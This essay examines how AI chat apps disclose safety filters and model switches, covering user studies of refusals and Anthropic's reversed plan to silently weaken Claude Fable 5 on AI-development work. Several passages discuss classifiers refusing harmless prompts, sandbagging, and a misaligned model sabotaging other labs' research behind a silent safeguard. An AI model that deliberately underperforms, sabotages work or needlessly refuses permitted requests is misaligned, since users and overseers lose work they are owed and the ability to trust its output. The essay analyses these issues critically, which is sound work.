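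OpenAI could fix the problem with earlier messages by giving the generator a list of which model wrote each reply. But an app that has this list could print the names itself. Asking the model is still a useful extra for people who use ChatGPT by voice, since they may have no screen for a label.

According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, on 3 October 2025 the company began routing these conversations to GPT-5 Instant instead, a faster model it had retrained to handle distress as well as its reasoning model did. This applied when the user had selected automatic switching or a non-reasoning model. OpenAI repeated that ChatGPT would name the active model "when asked". The notes for about the next eight months don't mention a label for these switches, though OpenAI could have added one without listing it. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, so the users who had complained most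 could no longer choose the model they wanted to keep.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) described updates that help ChatGPT notice risk that emerges gradually over a conversation. This seems better than judging each message alone, since a worrying pattern may be spread over many messages. But it also means that when ChatGPT becomes more cautious, the user may find nothing in their latest message to explain why.

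The release notes also describe other things that can change an answer. ChatGPT has used a smaller model when paying users reached their limit on a larger one, and it has moved old conversations to new models when OpenAI retired the originals. In early 2026 OpenAI accidentally reduced the thinking time on one setting, and restored it on 4 February. A user who got worse answers that winter might well have blamed a safety filter. A label with only the model's name wouldn't have revealed the mistake, because the model was the same. A useful notice therefore gives the reason for a change as well as the model.

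### What users see now

OpenAI uses visible messages for cybersecurity and biology. The one in Codex reads, "This request requires additional safety checks, which can take extra time", and lets users retry with a faster but possibly less capable model. When GPT-5.6 launched in mid-2026, OpenAI planned to use the same message in ChatGPT.

This notice is good in one respect, because users learn about the loss of ability before choosing the other model, whereas the 2025 router chose for them. The message after a failed check, "This content can't be shown", is much less helpful because it doesn't identify which component blocked the content, why, or for how long.

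The duration matters because OpenAI's checks can apply to a whole account, and its help page warned that work in Codex could affect requests in ChatGPT. A programmer who tests network security in Codex in the morning might wait longer than usual for a recipe in ChatGPT that evening. Nothing in the recipe request would explain the delay, but a message such as "Recent activity on your account led to this check" would, without having to reveal how much activity triggers a check.

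Claude's apps are clearer about fallback. Anthropic promises a notice that the model has switched and a label on the reply naming the model that answered. The label would have solved the student's problem with ChatGPT, since she could have looked back at the formal reply and seen which model wrote it. The notice and label work the same way in Claude's web, mobile and desktop apps, in Claude Code and in Claude for Microsoft 365, so users don't have to learn different signs for each.

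The label also matters because flagged requests don't all go to the same model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that flagged biology requests go from Fable 5.1 to Opus 5, while flagged requests about attacking computer systems go to the older Opus 4.8. "A less capable model" would be true in both cases, but users wouldn't know from it how much to adjust their trust.

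Anthropic warns on its help pages that text the user didn't type can trigger a switch. The checks cover files, search results and the app's memory. Memory is an especially hard cause to guess because the text may come from a conversation the user had weeks ago. The warning belongs in the notice too, since someone who assumes their own message caused the switch has no reason to look for other explanations.

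The titles of these pages could be better too. "Why Claude switched models" implies that Claude made the decision, although a classifier flagged the request and a router redirected it. The title isn't wrong, because Anthropic uses "Claude" for the product as well as the models, but readers who think of Claude as the assistant they were talking to will assume the generator decided to switch. "Why a safety filter switched your model" would avoid this confusion.

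### Wording that sounds like a verdict

Some Claude users get the message "Output blocked by content filtering policy". Anthropic's *Why am I receiving an 'Output blocked by content filtering policy' error?* explains that these blocks generally come from the company's efforts to keep Claude from reproducing existing material, and don't reflect a judgement about whether any content is appropriate. From the message alone, most people would probably think something in the reply was indecent or dangerous.

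If a student asks for a passage from a textbook chapter on childbirth and gets a filter message that doesn't mention copying, she may think the filter blocks anatomy. She might then replace the medical terms with vaguer ones, which would make her question worse without fixing the actual problem. If she had known the problem was copying, she could have asked for a summary.

Notices with more detail can have the same fault. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026) gave AI models creative tasks for designing interactive stories. Four of its harmless prompts to Claude Fable 5 were labelled "violative cyber content", and several further attempts got the same result. One prompt was about fitting a story to an existing outline, one was about game rules and two were about puzzles. Naming the category would have helped the researchers find the cause, but the word "violative" presents a broken rule as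 a fact, when a classifier had only estimated that they might have broken one.

Their paper also shows how easy it is to blame the wrong component. The text explains that OpenAI and Anthropic have introduced safety filters, yet the caption under the example reads "Claude Fable 5 miscategorized several prompts as dangerous". The same passage on refusals describes models that wouldn't invent details for a half-finished story because they had no facts to go on. Telling those models to act as a narrative designer solved the problem. That instruction can help a language model that has misunderstood its task, but there is no reason to expect it to work on a cybersecurity classifier.

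Older OpenAI wording was more personal: "Your conversations have multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk". OpenAI's help page adds that such a notice doesn't by itself mean the company has found a violation of its policies. Only people who go looking for that reassurance will see it, though it would fit in the notice as one short sentence.

### What studies of users have measured

There is plenty of evidence that people dislike refusals, and very little about whether they know where refusals come from.

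The largest study, Pasch's *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (2025), uses data from Chatbot Arena, where people send one prompt to two models and choose the better reply. Pasch kept the 49,938 single-prompt comparisons and labelled 3,500 replies by hand. The labels distinguish "ethical" refusals, where the stated reason is safety, legality or propriety, from "technical" refusals, where it is a limitation such as having no access to live data. A classifier trained on those labels sorted all the replies, with 88% accuracy on a test set.

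| Type of reply | Share of all comparisons won | Share won against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | – |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 4% |

Users can be expected to prefer an answer to a refusal, since they asked for an answer. The gap between the two kinds of refusal is more informative, and it remained after Pasch controlled for the models involved and the length of the replies. Ethical refusals won more often when they were longer or closer in meaning to the prompt, and an increase of one standard deviation in length went with a win rate 9 percentage points higher. They also did a little better when an automated moderation tool had flagged the prompt, winning 11% of the time compared with 7% for other prompts.

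Pasch recommends avoiding formulaic refusals and adding reasons or alternatives. The advice is sensible, but the study didn't test it by rewording refusals. Longer refusals may have won because they contained something useful, in which case padding a notice wouldn't help.

These results could also tempt designers to mislead people. If users mind technical refusals less, an app could raise its ratings by presenting a filter block as a fault, with a message such as "Something went wrong. Please try again." The student would retry without success and blame the service's reliability rather than its filters. Satisfaction is therefore a bad measure of a notice unless the developer also checks what users believe after reading it.

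Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*, came closer to studying beliefs. They read the moderation policies of 14 AI tools and found that only five clearly explained how to appeal without going to court. They also analysed 130 Reddit threads, with 3,839 comments, about moderation in creative work. For five of the six tools discussed there, users complained of unclear explanations, such as being told only that they had violated a policy.

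Some users asked the chatbot for the reason. One person had requested pencil sketches of foxes, and a filter blocked one image in four. ChatGPT replied that it didn't know why. Gao and colleagues call this explanation unhelpful, but it was probably the most honest answer available. Another user recognized the general problem, writing that ChatGPT "will just make up something based on the prompt".

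Without good explanations, people formed what the researchers call folk theories of how moderation works. One user noticed that ChatGPT "always quit" on friends who kept trying to break it, and suspected that it treated accounts differently. This was speculation, but plausible, since OpenAI later introduced checks on whole accounts.

Other users thought moderation was making their stories bland and cheerful. Gao and colleagues attribute that tone mainly to the models' training. If they are right, these users were blaming a filter for something the generator did, which is the reverse of blaming the generator for a block. But the researchers couldn't check what had happened in any particular case because they had no access to the tools' records.

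App reviews show a similar dislike. In *Understanding the Challenges and Opportunities of Generative AI Apps* (2025), the most common complaint about moderation was that it blocked harmless prompts (29%), while 6% of users complained that it let inappropriate content through. But people satisfied with a filter, or unaware of it, have little reason to mention it in a review.

None of these studies tested attribution. Pasch measured which reply people preferred, the app study counted complaints, and Gao and colleagues collected explanations that they couldn't compare with the truth. A developer can easily run a small attribution test by showing 200 people the same blocked conversation, half with the current notice and half with a new one. The developer would ask each person what stopped the reply, whether the next message will be affected, and what they would do now, then check the answers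 against the logs.

If 30 of the 100 people with the current notice choose a useful next step, and 50 of the 100 with the new one do, the difference is about three times its standard error, so luck is unlikely to explain it. Including a few conversations in which the generator itself refused would help, because otherwise a notice that leads people to blame a filter for everything would look like a success.

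### Notices that people ignore or fear

Users may stop reading notices if they see too many. Cockpit researchers had the same worry about alarms, and studies of chatbots don't show that chat users are different. The size of the problem depends on the user. According to Tech Jack Solutions' *Fable 5's Visible Fallback Is Live*, Anthropic's early data showed a fallback in fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions on average. Someone with 20 average sessions a week would see about one notice. But in July 2026, the filter caught almost every biology question, so a biology student would have seen notices far more often.

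Notices can also frighten people. A ChatGPT user in the study by Gao and colleagues described "becoming afraid of triggering arbitrary warnings" and eventually stopped using the image tool. In the OpenAI forum post *My Pro 5x Account Received a False "Cyber Abuse" Warning Email*, horiyuko157 complained of getting a warning without details after using Codex for ordinary HTML and CSS. A reply suggested that an automated system might have flagged a web editor the user had built as misuse, but added that only a manual review could confirm the cause.

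Both objections are good reasons to change how notices look and read, but weaker reasons to remove them. A label with the model's name doesn't interrupt users, who can ignore it for weeks and still find it when an answer seems odd. The fuller notice can appear once, when the mode changes, and then shrink to the label. The best remedy for the biology student was a more accurate filter, and Anthropic's retraining in August probably helped her more than any redesign of the notice could have.

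The fear in these examples seems to come largely from what the notices left out. Another user in the Reddit threads worried that each blocked prompt counted towards a hidden limit that would end in a ban. An email about "cyber abuse" that doesn't identify the request leaves its reader wondering which of several hundred tasks was the problem. A notice should say truthfully whether the block affects the account, even when the answer isn't reassuring. Users have more reason to know when it does, and hiding it would only delay the shock.

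A University of Chicago article about the study by Gao and colleagues lists two further recommendations: replacing some blocks with warnings, and publishing banned terms. Warnings would suit borderline requests but would add to the number of notices. A list of banned terms would have helped the user who found that "headshot" was blocked in a request for a portrait. Classifiers that assess a whole exchange have no such list to publish, and publishing one for weapons filters would mainly help people trying to get around them.

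The objection is strongest when somebody is in distress. A person who has just written about feeling hopeless shouldn't have to read that a system flagged their message as a risk. The app can still show the model's name in small type on the reply and link to the explanation.

### Rewriting a notice

"Output blocked by content filtering policy" is a good candidate for rewriting, because Anthropic has already published most of what the new version needs:

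> An automatic filter stopped this reply. This usually happens when a reply closely matches existing text, such as a book or web page. It isn't a judgement about your topic. You can ask for a summary or an explanation in new words. If you weren't asking for existing text, you can report this as a mistake.

The opening sentence identifies the filter as the component that acted, so the student won't think the generator objected to her question. It also states that the filter blocked the reply, so she needn't search her question for a forbidden word. "Usually" is necessary because Anthropic says only that these blocks "generally" have this cause. No other model answered, so the notice doesn't need to name one.

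The notice doesn't name the text the reply resembled. Naming the book would help the student a little, but the filter may not have that information, and someone trying to extract the book could use the title to check their progress.

The rewrite also leaves out any assurance about her account. Anthropic may warn or suspend people who repeatedly try to obtain copyrighted text, so "This won't affect your account" would be false for some readers. If the provider can confirm that a single block has no consequences, it should add "One block like this doesn't affect your account."

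On a phone, the developer might have room for only two lines:

> A filter stopped this reply, probably because it closely matched existing text. Ask for a summary, or report a mistake.

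## Deciding whether a safeguard may act silently

The wording of a notice matters only if the provider wants users to know that a safeguard acted. In June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with one safeguard it meant to keep hidden, then reversed the decision a day later after protests. The company's reasons for secrecy were better than many critics acknowledged, but they don't outweigh the drawbacks.

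### The launch and the reversal

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday, 9 June. The launch post listed three areas that the new classifiers covered: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs). In the post, Anthropic said it would send flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and promised to tell users whenever this happened.

Only the system card, a 319-page safety document, mentioned a fourth area, "frontier LLM development". Its examples included designing AI chips and building the systems that train large language models. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay from the day after the launch, quotes the original passage in full. Anthropic wrote that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer, but the safeguards would change its prompt or internal workings to make it less effective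 at this kind of work. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

The stated worry was that Fable 5 would speed up other developers building equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. Anthropic's terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but they would do little to stop developers willing to break them.

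Researchers found the passage within hours. Goldman (2026) collected their reactions in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called the measure "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolies. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led an Anthropic project to develop an AI scientist, complained that the model would become "a bit dumb" when someone used it to study Alzheimer's disease.

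Some critics objected to the restriction itself as well as the secrecy, so notifying users would not resolve all their objections. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai argued that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own frontier research while holding everyone else back.

Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that Anthropic gave in late on Wednesday. The company apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff" and announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as in the other areas. Developers using the API would get a reason for each refusal.

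On 11 June, Anthropic also rewrote the system card. The changelog records that an earlier version described different safeguards, but readers have to find the original wording in other people's quotations. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) already misdescribes the first version, reporting that it would have switched users to a less capable model. Users would have kept the same model in a weakened state, so the model's name in the response would not have revealed the change.

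### Anthropic's reasons for silence

Anthropic explained its original choice of an invisible safeguard in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. A visible safeguard takes time to build because it has to withstand people probing it. An invisible one can be targeted more narrowly, which let Anthropic release the model quickly with "very few false positives".

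Silent safeguards are harder to probe, because an attacker who sees a notice knows that the attempt failed, while a slightly worse answer is much harder to interpret. But this is true of every safety filter, and *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* asks why Anthropic didn't also use silence against cyberattacks, where misuse seems more urgent.

A silent safeguard could be dangerous in security work. If a hospital's security team asks a model to look for holes in its software, and a hidden safeguard makes the model miss them, the team would take the result as reassurance. A similar objection applies to AI development, where a weakened answer about training code could leave in a mistake that wastes weeks of computing time.

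Silence also may not have fooled the people Anthropic most wanted to stop. A spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the safeguards protect the lead of the US and its allies in AI chips and software, for example by keeping Claude from optimizing chips made by foreign adversaries. Groups like that have the money and staff to study a model closely. One commenter on the essay expected them to recognize weakened answers fairly soon, while ordinary users would never notice. Another doubted it, because outsiders would never have seen the model's full-strength work on these subjects. A more modest argument was that silence makes each attempt less informative, so an attacker needs more attempts and Anthropic has more chances to spot them.

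The most convincing argument for silence is the modest one that it would slow skilled attackers down. Anthropic gave up some of that advantage by announcing the policy, because a group that knows about hidden weakening can at least suspect it.

Anthropic's claim that a hidden safeguard can be narrower is plausible too. If attackers can see where a filter's boundary lies, the filter has to cover a wide margin around the forbidden material, which takes in harmless requests. The visible replacement did catch harmless requests. One commenter on the essay got Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5 while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. Anthropic had warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. In the revised card, Anthropic says it put robustness and coverage first in order to launch sooner, and would improve precision later.

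The harm each mistake does matters as well as the number of mistakes. The same commenter found the quality of Opus 4.8's work high and wouldn't have known about the switch without the notice, so this mistake probably did little harm. Suppose a visible filter wrongly flags 100 requests and each affected user loses 5 minutes, for a total of 500 minutes. A hidden filter wrongly weakens only 10 answers, but each user spends four hours looking for the cause, for a total of 2,400 minutes. In this invented example, the hidden filter wastes nearly five times as much time despite making a tenth as many mistakes.

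Anthropic's 0.03% doesn't show that mistakes were rare, either. As mkotlikov points out in *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, it measures how often the safeguard acts, not how often it acts on the wrong person. In a million requests, the safeguard would modify about 300 answers. The published figure would be the same whether all 300 users were building competing models or 200 of them were students, and nobody outside Anthropic could tell which was true.

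Users can help correct a visible filter. The day after launch, a writer for Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and was switched to Opus 4.8. By the time the writer's article appeared, the same question got a normal answer. One example doesn't prove that complaints fixed the filter, but Anthropic later cut biology fallbacks sharply in August.

Speed is the weakest of Anthropic's reasons for making the safeguard silent. Anthropic announced a visible version only a day after the launch and began introducing it that week, probably because it could reuse the fallback system it had built for the other areas. Without a silent safeguard, it would have had to launch a little later or start with a broader filter. Avoiding that choice had some value, but hardly enough to justify hiding the safeguard from users.

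### What users and researchers lose

According to the essay, user complaints led to much of the past improvement in Anthropic's filters. A silent safeguard cuts off those complaints, because people can't report a mistake they don't know about. It also gives the company less reason to look for mistakes. The safeguard could slowly spread to more subjects, and users who noticed worse answers couldn't tell whether the cause was the safeguard or an ordinary decline in the model.

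Researchers have a related problem because they can't tell whether a poor result reflects the model or the safeguard. Understanding AI reports that critics fear the policy would stop academics from benchmarking the model or using it for public-interest research. A commenter on the essay noted that the uncertainty also protects the company from correction. If outsiders get lower scores than Anthropic published, Anthropic can attribute the difference to the safeguard, and nobody else can confirm that explanation.

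mkotlikov also complains that customers would pay full price for a weakened answer and that the bill would not show the difference.

The most common objection was about trust. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that a model that gets less intelligent without notifying him is "categorically misaligned". The essay compares this to "sandbagging", a concern among AI safety researchers in which a model deliberately does worse than it can while appearing to try, but makes clear that here the company would be limiting the model, and the model's own values might be fine.

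"Sabotage" may be too strong a word for what Anthropic described. In the original card, Anthropic wrote that Claude would still respond helpfully, and mentioned no plan to plant errors. A model that does its best with reduced ability is different from one that inserts bugs on purpose, but an engineer with a broken program can't tell which one produced it.

Asking the model wouldn't settle whether a safeguard had affected its work. If the safeguard changed the model's activations or weights, the model might sincerely tell the engineer that the work was its best. If the safeguard instead added text to the prompt, keeping that text secret could require the model to mislead the user, which Anthropic's constitution rules out.

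AI companies already limit their models invisibly, since training makes a model worse at some tasks and no notice appears when this affects an answer. This could be used to defend silent safeguards, but a weakness from training is there for everyone who uses the model, so testers can measure it and publish what they find. With a silent safeguard, the same model has two levels of ability, and users aren't told which is active.

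Silent changes weren't entirely new. Anthropic's spam and malware filters could already change the prompt, although Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, believed this was the first time the company had announced interventions of this kind. The new part seems to be the stated plan to make the model less capable at legitimate technical work and to hide this from the people doing it.

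A silent safeguard could also hide a failure of alignment. In the same system card, Anthropic assesses the risk that a misaligned model might undermine research at other AI companies, and it rates the overall risk from misalignment as very low. But an engineer at another company would see much the same thing whether the model was sabotaging the work or Anthropic's safeguard was weakening it. If the model did start sabotaging work, its users might blame the safeguard and not report the problem.

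### Disclosing a policy and disclosing each use

Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing the policy, which let critics argue with it and customers decide whether to accept it. The company could have said nothing, as one commenter on the essay observed, and outsiders might have taken a long time to find out. But knowing that some answers are weaker doesn't help anyone judge a particular answer.

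The disclosure was also in the wrong place. Someone who read only the launch post would have seen three areas and a promise to inform users. They would reasonably have concluded that no notice meant no intervention, which was false for the fourth area. For that reader, the partial disclosure was worse than no mention of safeguards.

A provider has more options than staying silent or showing an immediate notice:

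| What the provider discloses | What a user can work out | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | Nothing at first |
| The policy | Some answers may be weaker | A reason to be suspicious |
| The policy, the subjects and how often it acts | Roughly how worried to be | A better idea of which subjects the filter covers |
| Each use, several weeks later | Which past results to repeat | A signal too slow for quick trial and error |
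| Each use, immediately | Whether the safeguard changed this answer | An immediate signal |

A delayed notice would keep some of the advantage of silence and still let a researcher correct an experiment before publishing it, but it would do little to help someone who had to act on the answer the same day. A provider could also give immediate notices only to users whose identity and purpose it had verified, though this would leave out students and hobbyists, who may find it hard to prove what they are doing.

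### How likely it is that a bad answer was modified

A policy without notices makes some people much more suspicious than others. Let *p* be the share of a person's requests that the safeguard modifies, *m* the share of modified answers that fail, and *o* the share of ordinary answers that fail. If an answer fails, the probability that the safeguard modified it is

*pm* ÷ [*pm* + (1 − *p*)*o*]

Suppose ordinary answers fail 10% of the time and modified answers 80% of the time. Both rates are invented.

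| Share of requests modified | Probability that a failed answer was modified |
|---|---|
| 0.03% | 0.24% |
| 3% | 20% |
| 30% | 77% |

The top row uses Anthropic's average. Out of 100,000 requests, the safeguard modifies 30. Of the resulting answers, 24 fail, and 9,997 of the unmodified answers also fail. A user like the nursing student, whose questions have nothing to do with training AI models, can disregard the safeguard and look for another explanation for a failed answer.

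In the bottom row, the safeguard modifies 300 of one person's 1,000 requests. Of those 300, 240 get bad answers, compared with 70 of the other 700, so when this person gets a bad answer, the safeguard is the most likely reason.

A rate of 30% is plausible given Anthropic's figures. If the affected organizations make up 0.1% of customers, send 0.1% of the traffic and receive all the modified answers, the safeguard modifies the answers to 30% of their requests (0.03% ÷ 0.1%). If they send ten times that much traffic, the rate is 3%. Within each organization, an engineer who builds training systems would have a higher rate than a colleague in the legal department.

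Under a silent policy, no user knows how often the safeguard modifies their requests. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance of being in the group whose requests are modified 30% of the time, and otherwise expects no modifications. The chance that the safeguard modifies any one request is then 3%, but if the answer fails, the chance that the request was modified rises to 20%. That is high enough to affect how the researcher works, even though the safeguard will probably never modify their requests.

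This helps explain why AI researchers reacted so strongly even though Anthropic's average was so low. The essay's author spoke to many friends who do safety research, and almost none could tell whether their work would trigger the safeguard. They were very hesitant to use Fable 5 at all. Most of them may have had nothing to worry about, but they had no way to find out.

A silent safeguard is harder to detect when the work is difficult. If ordinary answers in a researcher's field fail 60% of the time, a failure raises the probability that the safeguard modified the answer from 30% to only 36%, so the researcher learns almost nothing from it. Frontier research involves many tasks that even a full-strength model gets wrong, so the people with most reason to suspect the safeguard would also find it hardest to detect.

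Reliable notices make the calculation unnecessary, because if an answer fails and no notice appears, this safeguard wasn't the cause. Notices also help people whose requests never trigger the safeguard, because they don't have to wonder whether it caused a failure.

### Effects on the model

Anthropic also examined how the first safeguards affected the model. This was part of its research on model welfare, which considers whether a model could have interests that matter morally. Section 7.6 of the revised card reports two concerns.

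According to Anthropic, early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures in deployed copies of Mythos 5, which led to apparent distress. The behaviour resembled "answer thrashing", in which a model struggles to settle on an answer. Anthropic had documented this pattern in an earlier model, Mythos Preview. It then monitored Mythos 5's outward behaviour and internal activations for signs of distress. The version of the safeguard it launched caused no increase in these signs compared with the model without the safeguard.

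The second concern was that the safeguards might go against Mythos 5's preferences. Anthropic gave Claude models internal documents about the safeguards and interviewed them. Mythos 5 raised several objections. Anthropic reports that it had resolved the central ones by launch but doesn't list them. In other interviews, Mythos 5 asked for welfare checks on changes to its internals while it runs, and specifically mentioned the changes in Fable. It accepted steering for safety and research but expressed concern about wider uses. It preferred the visible fallback to the original safeguards but still had some concerns about the fallback.

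These are weak grounds for a conclusion about welfare. Anthropic doesn't test whether the model has experiences, and it warns that its emotion measurements also respond to the surface meaning of a text. Mythos 5's responses repeatedly included requests that the company not take its statements at face value. But the stated preference for fallback agrees with the users' complaints, so Anthropic didn't have to choose between them in this case.

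The reasoning failures matter even if models feel nothing. Anthropic wanted to make the model less effective in one subject, but its prototypes interfered with the model's reasoning. The company caught this before launch because it was looking for distress. A user who ran into the same fault would have seen a confused model and had no reason to suspect a safeguard. Filters that block a request or send it to another model can't cause this fault, because they don't change how the generator works.

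### Questions before approving a silent safeguard

Silence is easier to justify when it is temporary and aimed at a particular account. A provider that has evidence of a crime may reasonably avoid warning the suspect while it investigates. A classifier that checks everyone's requests needs a much stronger justification, because many of the people it affects will have done nothing wrong. Before approving one, a reviewer should ask:

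1. **What would go wrong if users could see it?** "Attackers could probe it" applies to every filter. The team should estimate how much longer silence would delay the people it wants to stop, and take into account that they may have read the policy.

2. **Why not block the request or use another model?** If the provider already has a visible fallback, the team should explain why it can't use it here. A launch date is a poor reason for a permanent design.

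3. **How often does it act on the wrong person?** The share of all traffic doesn't answer this. The team can run the classifier without letting it change any answers, then have people outside the team judge a random sample of the requests it flags. The reviewer should also see the rate for the most affected users, since an average can hide a rate of 30%.

4. **What is the worst thing a weakened answer could do to an innocent user?** Someone may rely on it to check a medical device or find a security hole. If a refusal would be safer than a bad answer, the safeguard should refuse.

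5. **Who will find the mistakes?** Users can't report them, so the provider has to pay people to look. There should also be a way for customers to ask whether the safeguard affected their past requests and get a true answer.

6. **What will the model and the support staff say?** The reviewer should ask both, "Did you weaken my answer?" If keeping the safeguard secret requires either of them to deny it, the reviewer should reject the design.

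7. **How will outside testers know what they measured?** They need a version without the safeguard or a record of every time it acted. Otherwise, the provider shouldn't present its own unrestricted scores as a description of the product.

8. **What else does it change?** The team should compare the model with and without the safeguard on unrelated tasks, in long conversations, and for repeated reasoning failures or signs of distress.

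9. **Who can extend it, and when does it end?** The reviewer should approve a written list of subjects and an expiry date, and any new subject should need a new review. If the safeguard also protects the company from competitors, someone without a stake in the company's profits should check what it actually targets.
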